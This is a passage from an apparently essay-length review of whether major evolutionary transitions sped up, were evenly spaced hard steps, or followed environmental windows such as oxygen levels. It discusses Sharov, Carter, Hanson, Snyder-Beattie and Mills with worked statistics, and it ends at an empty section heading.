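A base pair is one letter of the DNA sequence together with its partner on the opposite strand. If y is the number of functional base pairs and x is the time in billions of years, with the past negative, the best straight line through the logarithms is

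log₁₀ y = 8.64 + 0.89x.

On this line, functional DNA grew 7.8-fold per billion years. Its logarithm reaches zero (a single base pair) at x = −8.64/0.89, or about 9.7 billion years ago, whereas the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Sharov and Gordon accept that life therefore began elsewhere and reached the young Earth as bacterial spores. They give the date of origin a margin of 2.5 billion years either way. They also give a doubling time of 376 million years, although the slope of the original line gives about 340 million.

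Sharov had reasons to expect growth of this form. A gene that improves the proofreading of DNA helps every other gene survive, including genes that arise later. New genes usually start as copies of old ones, so a large genome has more raw material for them. It also supports more kinds of cells and chemical reactions in which new genes can be useful.

Even if the line is right, it does not show that transitions accelerate. With a constant doubling time, complexity takes as long to grow from one million base pairs to ten million as from ten million to a hundred million, so transitions at each tenfold increase would be evenly spaced. The intervals would shrink only if the doubling time fell. Sharov and Gordon think it did, because they calculate doubling times of 1,080 million years for archaea and 756 million for bacteria, much longer than for the line as a whole. But this compares lineages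 that still exist side by side. The five points show no steady increase in speed. With the middle of the range for eukaryotes, growth per billion years was about threefold between the first two points, over twentyfold between the next two, back to threefold from worms to fish, and faster again from fish to mammals.

The referees' reports, which the journal printed with Sharov's paper, were severe. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called the work "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times had also improved along a straight line, but that it would be foolish to use them to predict when he would break the world record. He also thought that life must have started with a jump from nothing to a genome of some minimum size, which would make extending the line down to one base pair meaningless. Sharov replied that the first hereditary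 systems were probably far simpler than any genome and grew by small steps.

Eugene Koonin objected that the line joins two very different groups, prokaryotes and eukaryotes. Prokaryotes were the only life on Earth for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, and he knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time. The single point for prokaryotes, like the one for eukaryotes, is based on the smallest genomes of living species, most of them parasites that may have lost genes. Sharov chose these sizes to avoid exaggerating the age of life, since larger early genomes would flatten the line and push its starting point further back. He also left out plants because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates. This is reasonable for tracking the leading lineage, but the line therefore describes only the fastest growth.

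Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, examined the statistics. Errors in the dates make a fitted line flatter than the true one, and a flatter line reaches one base pair further back in time. To correct for this, they multiplied the slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²,

where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. With an error of 0.5 billion years and a spread of 1.36 billion, λ is about 1.14. The corrected line still reaches one base pair 8.5 billion years ago, but the 95% prediction interval around it now extends to 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth. The result removes the claim that the data rule out an origin on Earth. It is not positive evidence for one, because the Earth's age lies at the very edge of the interval.

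Juckett (2026) later broadened the extrapolation in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, fitting lines to seven features, including genome size, the number of genes and the energy needed to build a cell. The lines led back to an average starting date of 8.6 billion years ago. He calls the analysis speculative and lists its assumptions, among them that living species preserve the complexity their group had when it first evolved and that complexity grew at the same rate in prebiotic chemistry as in later life. Every line depends on these assumptions, so using more features does not help much if they are wrong.

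The genome data are also hard to reconcile with acceleration if life began on Earth. Sharov calculates that functional DNA must in that case have grown by five orders of magnitude in the first few hundred million years and by only three in the following 3.5 billion, so growth would have slowed sharply after the start. Supporters of a steady or rising pace over the whole history of life have to place its origin before the Earth existed.

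In *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution*, Koonin (2007) proposes that the pace of evolution repeatedly rises and falls. In his model, each transition begins with a short phase of very rapid evolution, in which genes move freely between lineages and combine in many ways. A few successful combinations then settle into separate lineages, gene exchange declines, and evolution slows. He points out that the main branches of bacteria, eukaryotes and animals seem to appear abruptly, without intermediate forms, and that biologists struggle to tell in what order they split. The usual explanation is that the splits happened close together and later mutations erased the traces. Under either explanation, evolution can be very fast during a transition without the next transition coming sooner.

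## The view that a few improbable steps are spread evenly over time

Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, nearly halfway through the roughly ten billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) took the similarity between these two timescales as evidence that human evolution depended on one or two very improbable events. If he was right, the hard steps towards humans should fall at roughly even intervals, without speeding up.

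The match is odd because the two times have different causes. Nuclear physics determines how long the Sun lasts, while the time intelligent observers take to evolve depends on mutation and selection. One could easily have been a thousand times as long as the other.

As Mills and colleagues reconstruct the argument, Carter considered three possibilities for the average time that evolution needs to produce observers on a planet like Earth. If it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth, and he could think of no reason for the delay. If it is about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the match is a coincidence. He preferred the third possibility, that the average is much longer. Most planets then become uninhabitable before observers evolve. On the few where observers do evolve, they must do so before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and they usually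 appear after much of the habitable period has passed.

This reasoning relies on an observation selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet where people evolved, so their own existence doesn't show that such planets are common. The argument is weaker where it rejects the first possibility. Carter could find no reason for a delay, but Mills and colleagues think slow changes in the Earth's surface caused one.

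Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws and hard in a dozen.

### Why hard steps should be evenly spaced

Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, on a planet that stays habitable for a time T. Once step i becomes possible, it has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, so the average wait for it is 1/λᵢ. The probability density for the steps to happen at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is

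λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) · λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂ − t₁)) · … · λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ − tₙ₋₁)).

For a hard step, 1/λᵢ is much longer than T. No actual wait can exceed T on a planet that succeeds, so every exponential is close to 1, and the whole expression is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which does not depend on the dates. Every sequence of dates that fits within T is therefore about equally likely, as if someone had drawn n dates at random between 0 and T and sorted them.

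The chance that a planet completes all the steps in time is approximately

λ₁λ₂…λₙ · Tⁿ/n!.

The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets complete them all, but it has almost no effect on when the steps occur on the planets that do. For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and needs two steps, with average waits of 100 billion and 10,000 billion years. Only about one such planet in 55,000 completes both. On the planets that do, the first step comes after about 2 billion years on average and the second after about 4 billion, even though the second is a hundred times harder.

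For step m to happen close to time t, one of the random dates must fall there, m − 1 must fall earlier and n − m later. The density for its date is therefore

n!/((n − m)!(m − 1)!) · t^(m−1)(T − t)^(n−m)/Tⁿ,

and its average date is mT/(n + 1). McCabe and Lucas (2010), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, print this density without the exponent on T, although the functions they work out from it are correct. The n dates divide the habitable time into n + 1 intervals with the same average length, T/(n + 1). These include the wait before the first step and the time left after the last.

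An easy step with an average wait of only 10 million years will usually follow the previous step within a few tens of millions of years, and the hard steps will spread out over the remaining time.

The economist Robin Hanson independently reached the result about difficulty and applied it to the origin of life. Life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable, which many people take as a sign that it starts easily. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, replies that this evidence comes from a planet where intelligent life evolved. On such a planet, even a very improbable origin of life must have happened early enough to leave time for the other steps.

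Life could have evolved along many possible paths, and conditions changed over time. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to any branching tree of possible paths. Aldous also showed that the steps remain similarly distributed if the chance of each one starts near zero and grows in proportion to the time spent waiting for it. The abstract of *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) concludes that the objection from branching paths "has no force". But Aldous warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

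### How uneven the intervals can be

The spacing is even only on average. With five hard steps in 5 billion years, the six intervals have a mean length of 0.83 billion years. But random dates cluster, so the shortest of the six intervals averages 0.14 billion years and the longest about 2 billion. A history with such different intervals would be normal under the hard-steps view.

The intervals are also interchangeable, so any order of long and short ones is equally likely. Three intervals can come in six orders, so there is a one in six chance that each is shorter than the one before. McShea's three waits between levels of nesting do shorten this way, but with odds of one in six, their order alone is weak evidence of acceleration. Four successively shorter intervals would be better evidence, because the chance of that order is one in 24.

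Hanson does not always allow for this much variation. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, he reasons that because the Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years, past intervals between hard steps should be about that long, so a hard step within the last half-billion years is unlikely. Three hard steps in 6 billion years do give an average interval of 1.5 billion years, but any given interval has a 23% chance of being shorter than half a billion years.

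### How many steps there were

The time left after the last step should be about T/(n + 1), so it can be used to estimate n. In 1983 Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns hydrogen, which left about 5 billion of the 10 billion years. This suggests one hard step, or at most two. According to Mills and colleagues, his candidates for these steps were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

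The estimated number of steps rose when climate models showed that the brightening Sun would end complex life much sooner, in about a billion years. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, put the number below ten, with a best guess of four. Four steps fit a planet that became habitable 4 billion years ago and has a billion years left, because 5 billion years divided by (4 + 1) is 1 billion. Watson also derived the distribution of dates for each step and suggested that some of the hard steps were major transitions.

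This method has a wide margin of error because it uses only one interval. If four-fifths of the habitable time has passed, the chance that n random dates all fall within the past is 0.8ⁿ, which is still about 7% for twelve steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later analysis by Waltham included models with up to twelve steps in its 95% range.

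Carter's own revision gave a range of four to eight steps. He settled on five if evolution happened entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and later reached Earth. The six are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes, sex about 1.2 billion years ago, animals about 0.6 billion years ago, and human civilisation. He took the four intermediate steps from the palaeontologist William Schopf and said the intervals ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years.

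That range depends on Carter's date for eukaryotes. He writes that they certainly existed 1.8 billion years ago and that some evidence goes back to about 2.5 billion. With the older date, the intervals from photosynthetic bacteria onwards are 1.0, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.6 billion years. The younger date changes the first interval to 1.7 billion years and the second to 0.6 billion. Both sets are consistent with the hard-steps view, but the spacing looks much less regular with the date that Carter considered certain.

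Carter also had to account for the late arrival of oxygen, which large animals needed. If some process outside biology caused the delay, the time available for animals and intelligence to evolve began less than a billion years ago, and he calculated that the number of hard steps would fall back to one or two. He instead followed Schopf in treating the oxygen as a product of evolution, which made the wait for oxygen part of the wait for a hard step. On this account, sex led to more varied organisms, more of their carbon was buried in sediment, and less of it remained to combine with oxygen.

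### Fitting the 1995 list

McCabe and Lucas tested the 1995 list more directly. They left out insect colonies and gave each of the other seven transitions a date, counted from the start of habitability 4 billion years ago. For each one, they calculated the chance that it would have happened by its estimated date if all seven were hard. They then repeated the calculation with protocells, chromosomes and prokaryotes merged into a single step.

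| Transition | Billions of years after the start | Chance by that date, seven steps | Chance by that date, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells | 0.2 | 25% | – |
| Chromosomes | 0.4 | 10% | – |
| Prokaryotic cells | 0.5 | 3% | 41% |
| Eukaryotic cells | 2.1 | 33% | 70% |
| Sex | 2.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Animals, plants and fungi | 2.8 | 11% | 27% |
| Humans with language | 4.0 | 21% | 33% |

They count percentages near 50 as a good fit and conclude that five steps fit much better than seven. The percentages differ from 50 by an average of 32 points in the seven-step model and 14 points in the five-step model.

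This measure exaggerates the difference. If a model is correct, each percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the average distance from 50 should be about 25 points. The seven-step model's average distance is not much larger than that, and the five-step model's is smaller than random dates would usually produce.

The better argument against seven hard steps is the 3% in the third row, because seven random dates will rarely include three in the first tenth of the available time. But McCabe and Lucas mention evidence of liquid water 4.3 billion years ago, and if the Earth was habitable from then on, the 3% rises to about 7.5%.

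Watson had already concluded that at most one of the three early transitions was hard. McCabe and Lucas raise another possibility, that the first two took place elsewhere in the Galaxy. The seven-step model fits about as well as the five-step one if habitability began 6 billion years ago. But the Sun and its planets are only about 4.6 billion years old, so life would have had to travel here from another star.

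### Which events could be hard steps

Mills and colleagues say that Hanson and Watson, among others, made a category error by using the 1995 list in this way. The list was never meant as a set of milestones on the way to human intelligence, and an entry can meet its criteria without being improbable or necessary for humans. For example, some versions of the list count naked mole-rat colonies as a major transition, but humans would exist without them.

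The objection is sound for the list as a whole, because the selection effect behind the even spacing applies only to events that had to happen before there could be observers. McCabe and Lucas excluded insect colonies because they expected that transition to be fast, not because it lies outside human ancestry. The remaining entries still need separate evidence that they were improbable. Multicellularity is a doubtful case because it arose many times. A major transition can still be a hard step, but its place on the list is not evidence that it was one.

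In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed criteria for identifying improbable steps. According to Mills and colleagues, the criteria were that a step happened only once, that it involved many genes, and that an intelligent species could not have evolved without it. The second criterion was a check on the first, because a trait that depends on many genes should leave traces in a lineage that loses it, which would make earlier origins hard to miss.

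Mills and colleagues surveyed the lists published since then and picked out the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animal multicellularity, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years. The longest gaps, at 1.1 to 1.4 billion years, are only two to three times the shortest, at 0.5 to 0.6 billion. Mills and colleagues reject the hard-steps view but accept that this regularity makes it more plausible.

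The support is weaker than it looks, because the gaps are more regular than the theory predicts. Four random intervals all fall within a factor of three of one another only about 10% of the time. That isn't rare enough to count against the theory, but much more uneven gaps would have fitted it at least as well. The choice of candidates may also have made the gaps look more even. Mills and colleagues note that Hanson and Watson added rough evenness to the criteria for a hard step, and anyone who chooses candidates partly for their spacing cannot then use the spacing as evidence.

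### Estimating how hard the steps were

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps at four and estimated their difficulty, whereas earlier authors had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. The four are the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sex, and human intelligence. In the main version of their analysis, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the first three transitions happened 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago, intelligence arrived at about the present, and complex life has another billion years left.

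They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the data, and revises it using the data. Their prior for the average wait was log-uniform, so each tenfold range was equally probable. It covered average waits from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. To allow for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would finish in time.

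The dates rule out very short average waits, since a transition that usually takes 100 million years would hardly ever take a billion, but they do not rule out very long ones. As the average wait increases, the corrected probability density levels off at n!/Tⁿ, the same value as for sorted random dates. The fossil record therefore cannot be used to distinguish an average wait of 1,000 billion years from one a million times longer.

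Before the dates of the transitions were included, the four-step model gave an 18% probability that the waits were short enough for a planet like Earth to have more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Including the dates cut that probability to 0.03%. The model then gave an 89% probability that the chance was below one in 10²⁴, which is about one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

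The dates rule out short waits, but the prior sets the upper limit. In the three-step model, which leaves out sex, cutting the longest permitted average wait to about 6 billion years shifts half of the probability to cases where intelligence has more than a 10% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit far too strict. Some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many independent changes, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no element. This is a good reason to allow for enormous waits, but it does not show that any transition required one.

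They also tried a version in which the environment blocked some of the steps: land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made short waits more likely, but over 60% of the probability remained on chances below one in 10¹². Discovering a second, independent origin of a transition would change the result much more, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition.

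Another way to reverse the result is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. This makes easy steps more probable, because they would produce many more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues decline to rely on the assumption because it would also support almost any bizarre theory that included enough observers.

In their model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time a planet stays habitable. With four steps, a planet that is habitable for ten times as long has 10,000 times the chance. Red dwarfs can last a trillion years, so if planets around them were as suitable as the Earth, most observers should live around red dwarfs rather than stars like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore make the testable prediction that something else reduces the habitability of such planets by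 a factor of more than 10,000.

In a review for Inference, Charles Lineweaver, an astrobiologist at the Australian National University, objected that the conclusion about other planets assumes intelligent life there has to go through similar transitions. On Earth, the transitions to eukaryotic cells, sex and human-like intelligence happened only in the lineage that led to humans, while hundreds of other lineages evolved in other directions. He compares this reasoning to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift in English to estimate when it will happen on other planets.

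Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022). He argued that if Earth is a random example of the planets that produced advanced life, its chance of producing it should be fairly typical of those planets. He also argued that some advanced civilisations would probably become visible across their galaxy, and that since nobody has seen one, few stars can have produced them. Lineweaver answered that "advanced life" describes one species, not a general category. Any natural group that included both humans and aliens, he said, would also have to include chimpanzees, which are more closely related to humans than aliens would be.

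The two disagree about whether different lineages could evolve human-like intelligence or whether it is simply a feature of one species. This affects estimates of how common intelligence is elsewhere. It matters less for the intervals between steps on Earth, because the even-spacing calculation requires only that the steps were necessary for the existence of the observers now dating them.

### Catastrophes and bunching near the present

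The standard calculation assumes that a step is permanent once achieved. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) dropped this assumption in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* and found that hard steps could then cluster towards the present.

Imagine that land vertebrates took a hard step to evolve and that intelligence requires another. A catastrophe that killed all land vertebrates would mean starting again from an earlier stage, and a repeat of the first step would be very unlikely. The planets with observers will therefore mostly be those where the second step came before such a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at a rate μ, the chance of avoiding one for a time t is

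e^(−μt).

When catastrophes are frequent, the wait for the next step on successful planets averages about 1/μ, where μ is the rate of catastrophes. If a catastrophe happened every 250 million years, the average wait would be about 250 million years, however hard the step was.

In their simulations, intelligence required six steps, each with an average wait a thousand times the planet's habitable lifetime. In one set of simulations, catastrophes threatened the last three steps, and the risk tripled with each step. They chose this pattern because a catastrophe that destroys all complex multicellular life also destroys all land vertebrates, and one that destroys all land vertebrates also destroys all the large-brained ones. At intermediate rates of catastrophe, the intervals between steps became shorter and shorter. At the highest rate, the vulnerable steps clustered just before intelligence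 appeared.

In another set, catastrophes threatened only the first two steps and sent life back to the beginning. When catastrophes were frequent, the early steps came in quick succession and the rest were evenly spaced. This undermines Watson's argument about the first three major transitions, because all three could have been hard if life was fragile until it had completed them. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect, because a hard step has to happen before the lineage takes an easier route into one.

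The intervals shrink because observers can only look back on a history that escaped the catastrophes. This acceleration doesn't require evolution to become more efficient, since the chance of each step per unit of time stays the same throughout. The catastrophes don't need to have happened on Earth either.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested the idea that there were no hard steps and catastrophes alone delayed intelligence. On this view, gamma-ray bursts from exploding stars kept setting life back until the bursts became less frequent. They rejected this idea because such bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, whereas eukaryotic cells took well over a billion years to evolve in the oceans. The fossil record also doesn't show land vertebrates repeatedly arising and dying out before the present ones.

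The catastrophe model makes the hard-steps view harder to test, because different rates of catastrophe can produce an early cluster of steps, even spacing or an acceleration towards the present. A series of shrinking intervals would therefore no longer be clear evidence against hard steps. Independent estimates of the rates would help, but published estimates for gamma-ray bursts severe enough to cause a mass extinction range from one every 170 million years to one every 13.8 billion years. Even at the higher rate, such bursts would shorten the intervals only if they wiped out every lineage that had completed the latest step, and most mass extinctions leave survivors.

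## The view that the environment set the schedule

Mills and colleagues think the environment delayed the evolution of intelligence on Earth, whereas Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed it. The air had almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history, and it has reliably had enough for people only in the last tenth. In their 2025 model, no step towards humans was improbable over the lifetime of the biosphere. Each step became likely once the planet's surface could support it, and humans evolved late because the conditions they need took so long to develop.

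### The windows

Mills and colleagues define the "window of habitability" for a kind of organism as the time during which it could both originate and survive. They discuss windows for the five most popular candidates for hard steps. The oxygen levels below are percentages of today's level, so 1% means about 0.2% of the air.

| Event | Proposed condition | When the Earth met it | Early evidence of the event |
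|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Liquid water and no more sterilising meteorite impacts | Between 4.5 and 3.9 Ga | Chemical traces from about 3.7 Ga |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Seas below about 70°C, or more land and fresh water | Unknown | The rise of oxygen by 2.4 to 2.2 Ga |
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% oxygen | By 2.4 to 2.2 Ga, perhaps earlier | Fossils from about 1.65 Ga |
| Animals | About 0.1 to 1% oxygen | Disputed, but probably not before 2.4 to 2.2 Ga | Fossils from about 0.6 Ga |
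| *Homo sapiens* | 53 to 59% oxygen | Reliably since 0.42 to 0.40 Ga | Fossils from the last few hundred thousand years |

The case for an environmental window is strongest for eukaryotic cells and humans. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably used oxygen to release energy from food and to make sterols. The oxygen threshold for humans is based on the air at the highest permanent settlements. Fire needs even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level, but the atmosphere probably reached both levels around the same time. An intelligent animal with a different body might need a different amount of oxygen, so the human threshold is a better guide to when humans could live than to when intelligence could evolve.

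The window for photosynthesis is much less certain. Cyanobacteria, the bacteria that first released oxygen, cannot grow today above about 73°C. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, in which case the bacteria could not have grown there until the water cooled. But many climate models give temperatures between 0 and 40°C, at which heat would not have been an obstacle. Geochemists also disagree about whether oxygen reached the level animals need shortly before animals appeared or long before.

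These windows cover only part of the 1995 list. Mills and colleagues propose no separate window for chromosomes or the genetic code. Oxygen cannot explain when language began, because there had already been enough oxygen for 400 million years.

### Why an event might seem to have happened only once

The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three other explanations for why it might seem so: other lineages that took a similar step died out, the first lineage to take it blocked later ones, or the first lineage destroyed the conditions that had made the step possible.

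The argument about lost lineages comes from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij's paper *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), which compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers and language, and the repeated ones included eyes, ears and venom injection. Most of the unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were younger. Vermeij suggested that ancient innovations look unique because the other cases have been lost over time.

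He also showed how easily this could happen. One of his examples of a repeated innovation is the labral tooth, a shell projection that some marine snails use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that 50 to 75% of the groups that had independently evolved such an innovation fairly recently and left fossils contained five species or fewer, and groups that small are at high risk of extinction. If two closely related lineages evolved the same innovation long ago, saturation of their genetic differences could also make two origins look like one.

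*Paulinella*, the amoeba that Szathmáry used as an example of a limited transition, illustrates the problem. Mills and colleagues date its capture of a photosynthetic bacterium to between 90 and 140 million years ago, earlier than Szathmáry did. The bacterium's descendants now depend on proteins that the amoeba makes and sends to them, as chloroplasts do in plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, while the much older capture that produced plants and most algae has over half a million living descendant species. If the *Paulinella* lineage had died out a billion years ago, biologists almost certainly could not tell from any fossils it left that it had acquired its plastids independently, and the older capture would appear unique.

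The example shows that a second origin can go almost unnoticed, and that capturing a plastid is not extremely improbable for a cell that is already a eukaryote. We can infer little from it about how the first eukaryotic cell arose, because that required a merger between two prokaryotes. Nobody has confirmed another merger of that kind, although some early fossils might come from one.

Another possible explanation for Vermeij's comparison is that early evolution really was less repetitive. Erwin (2015), in *Was the Ediacaran–Cambrian Radiation a unique evolutionary event*, describes Vermeij's approach as implicitly uniformitarian, meaning that it treats ancient innovations as products of the same processes as recent ones. Vermeij's later work with Tracy Thomson on molluscs makes this assumption less safe. UC Davis, his university, reports that early molluscs evolved a unique trait about once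 every 2 million years, but that from roughly 444 million years ago the rate fell to about one every 9 million years. Mollusc shells fossilise well, so lost lineages are a less convincing explanation for molluscs than for single cells from two billion years ago.

Even if few lineages were lost, an early success could have prevented others. In what ecologists call a priority effect, the species that arrives first uses the available resources and makes it harder for similar species to establish themselves. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models how this might work for phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy. Phototrophy evolved at least twice. One form uses chlorophyll and related pigments, and the other uses the pigment retinal attached to a small protein.

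They described the energy that a system produces per unit of protein as

F = VL/(K + L),

where L is the brightness of the light, V is the maximum output and K is the brightness at which output reaches half of V. In dim light F is close to (V/K)L, so a high V/K is an advantage. In bright light F approaches V. Chlorophyll systems have the higher V/K because they catch more light and get more energy from each photon, and retinal systems have the higher V because their machinery is so small. In a fuller version of the model, the two are equally good at about a twentieth of the brightest light tested, which was similar to full sunlight at the equator. A newly evolved third system would be inefficient at first, so it would lose to chlorophyll in dim light and to retinal in bright light.

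This raises the question of how the second system became established. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal came first. Chlorophyll systems can power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living material, which retinal systems cannot do, so even a poor chlorophyll system would have been useful.

The model gives a good reason why phototrophy has not evolved a third time. But it compares systems that already work, so it does not show how long the first one took to evolve. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the step on which the later windows depend, evolved only among organisms that used chlorophyll, and apparently only once. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that priority effects might also explain why life and eukaryotic cells seem to have single origins, but they did not model either case. The idea may not apply broadly, because algae had existed for some 900 million years and still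 did not prevent the ancestor of *Paulinella* from taking in a bacterium. They may have limited the success of *Paulinella*, since it has so few species.

According to Mills and colleagues, Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call the remaining explanation "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began when the air had no oxygen. Its descendants then added oxygen to the air, which would now prevent life from starting again in the same way. Humans might be a more recent case, if they drove other hominins with similar abilities to extinction.

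For the origin of life, all three explanations are possible. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have started at least ten times and left only one surviving lineage. If there were ten origins and each lineage had a one in ten chance of surviving to the present, the chance that exactly one survived, given that at least one did, is about 59%. A single surviving lineage is therefore weak evidence of a single origin. It is not evidence of many origins either, so these explanations mainly remove a reason to believe in hard steps.

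### What the view predicts about spacing

If every step is easy once its window opens, the date of each one depends on two things: when its window opened and when the previous step happened. Let wᵢ be the date on which the window for step i opens, and xᵢ the wait once the step becomes possible, with all dates counted forwards from the formation of the Earth. Then

tᵢ = max(wᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + xᵢ.

When the waits are short, the intervals between steps are roughly the intervals between windows.

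Suppose that three steps each take 50 million years and that their windows open 3,000, 1,000 and 900 million years ago. The steps happen 2,950, 950 and 850 million years ago, so the intervals between them are 2,000 and 100 million years. If the middle window had opened 2,900 million years ago instead, the intervals would be 100 and 2,000 million years, and evolution would seem to have slowed down, although the steps are equally easy in both cases. The view therefore predicts neither even spacing nor acceleration, but either could result from the planet's history.

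This makes the intervals a poor test of the view, since almost any pattern would fit. A better test is how soon each step followed the opening of its window. The oldest eukaryote fossils formed at least 550 million years after oxygen rose, though eukaryotes may be much older than their fossils. Humans appeared about 400 million years after oxygen reached a suitable level. Neither wait is long enough to make a step hard in Carter's sense, because the Earth should be habitable for more than five billion years in total. But the human wait is almost as long as the history of land vertebrates, so oxygen alone explains very little about when humans evolved during that time.

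The windows weaken the argument for several hard steps late in the sequence. If the human window opened 400 million years ago and stays open for another billion years, humans appeared after only 29% of it had passed. The chance of their appearing so early is an unremarkable 29% if the window contained one hard step, but only about 2% if it contained three. The calculation is consistent with one hard step after oxygen rose and others before it.

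### Whether an open window is enough

Mills and colleagues accept that a better environment only removes an obstacle and does not explain how an innovation arose. A step could therefore be impossible until the environment allowed it and still be very improbable afterwards. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* attributes the rarity of some major innovations to the number of factors that had to be present together. If animals needed both oxygen and several unusual changes in their cells, evidence of enough oxygen would show only that one requirement was met.

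Researchers may also confuse a group's origin with its later success. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes macroevolutionary lags, in which a group exists for a long time before it diversifies or becomes ecologically dominant. So if a group's first fossils appear after a rise in oxygen, the group might have existed before the rise and only become common after it.

A more serious difficulty is that life itself opened some of the windows. Nearly all the oxygen in the air comes from photosynthesis. If the evolution of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, the windows for eukaryotes, animals and humans all had to wait for an improbable biological event, and hard steps would partly have set the environmental schedule. In his revised argument, Carter had similarly treated oxygen as a product of evolution.

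Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen was probably bound to rise once cyanobacteria existed. Estimates of the delay range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years, but on any of them the rise needed only time. In some models, the ordinary cycling of elements between rocks, water and living things also produces the later increases in oxygen. This is a reasonable answer for everything after photosynthesis evolved. For photosynthesis itself, they can offer only the possibility that cyanobacteria suppressed later competitors, and the disputed evidence about hot seas.

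One explanation for the last great rise in oxygen, from a paper that Mills and colleagues cite, is that the earliest land plants caused it. If that is right, human existence depended on plastids even though no human ancestor had them. *Paulinella* is then relevant to human origins too, because it is evidence that acquiring plastids, at least, was a step outside the human lineage that was not especially hard.

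The model also leaves part of Carter's original coincidence unexplained. The Earth took over four billion years to acquire oxygen-rich air and has perhaps one billion habitable years left. If geology and the ageing of the Sun are independent, there is no obvious reason for their timescales to be so close. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have been slow and that oxygen could rise much sooner on other planets, which would make the match an accident of this planet. If the Earth was unusually fast, most planets would become uninhabitable before they had enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that improbable changes of this kind would be "geologic" hard steps, and that nobody yet knows how typical the Earth's pace was.

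Two 2026 preprints defend the possibility of hard steps. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) does not respond directly to the model, but it repeats Hanson's point that life's early start may be a selection effect.

The other preprint responds to the model directly. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were intrinsically hard, and they object that the list of five candidates does not explicitly include either. A code is useless without machinery to read it, but in a cell the code also specifies that machinery. If C is the code and I is the machinery that interprets it, a working system needs

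I = f(C) and C = g(I),

where f describes how the code specifies the machinery and g how the resulting organism preserves and copies the code. Both must hold at once. Prokopenko and colleagues suspect that evolution can approach such a state only along a narrow path, much as a ball can roll to the middle of a saddle only along its ridge and otherwise falls off the side.

This identifies a difficulty that more oxygen would not remove. But they present it as a conjecture, and a narrow path is not necessarily slow, since a large population of microbes can make an enormous number of attempts. To show that the code was a hard step, they would need to estimate the expected wait and compare it with the time available. Leaving out the code is also a smaller omission than it seems, because Mills and colleagues trace the origin of life to LUCA, which already had a code.

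### How to test the view

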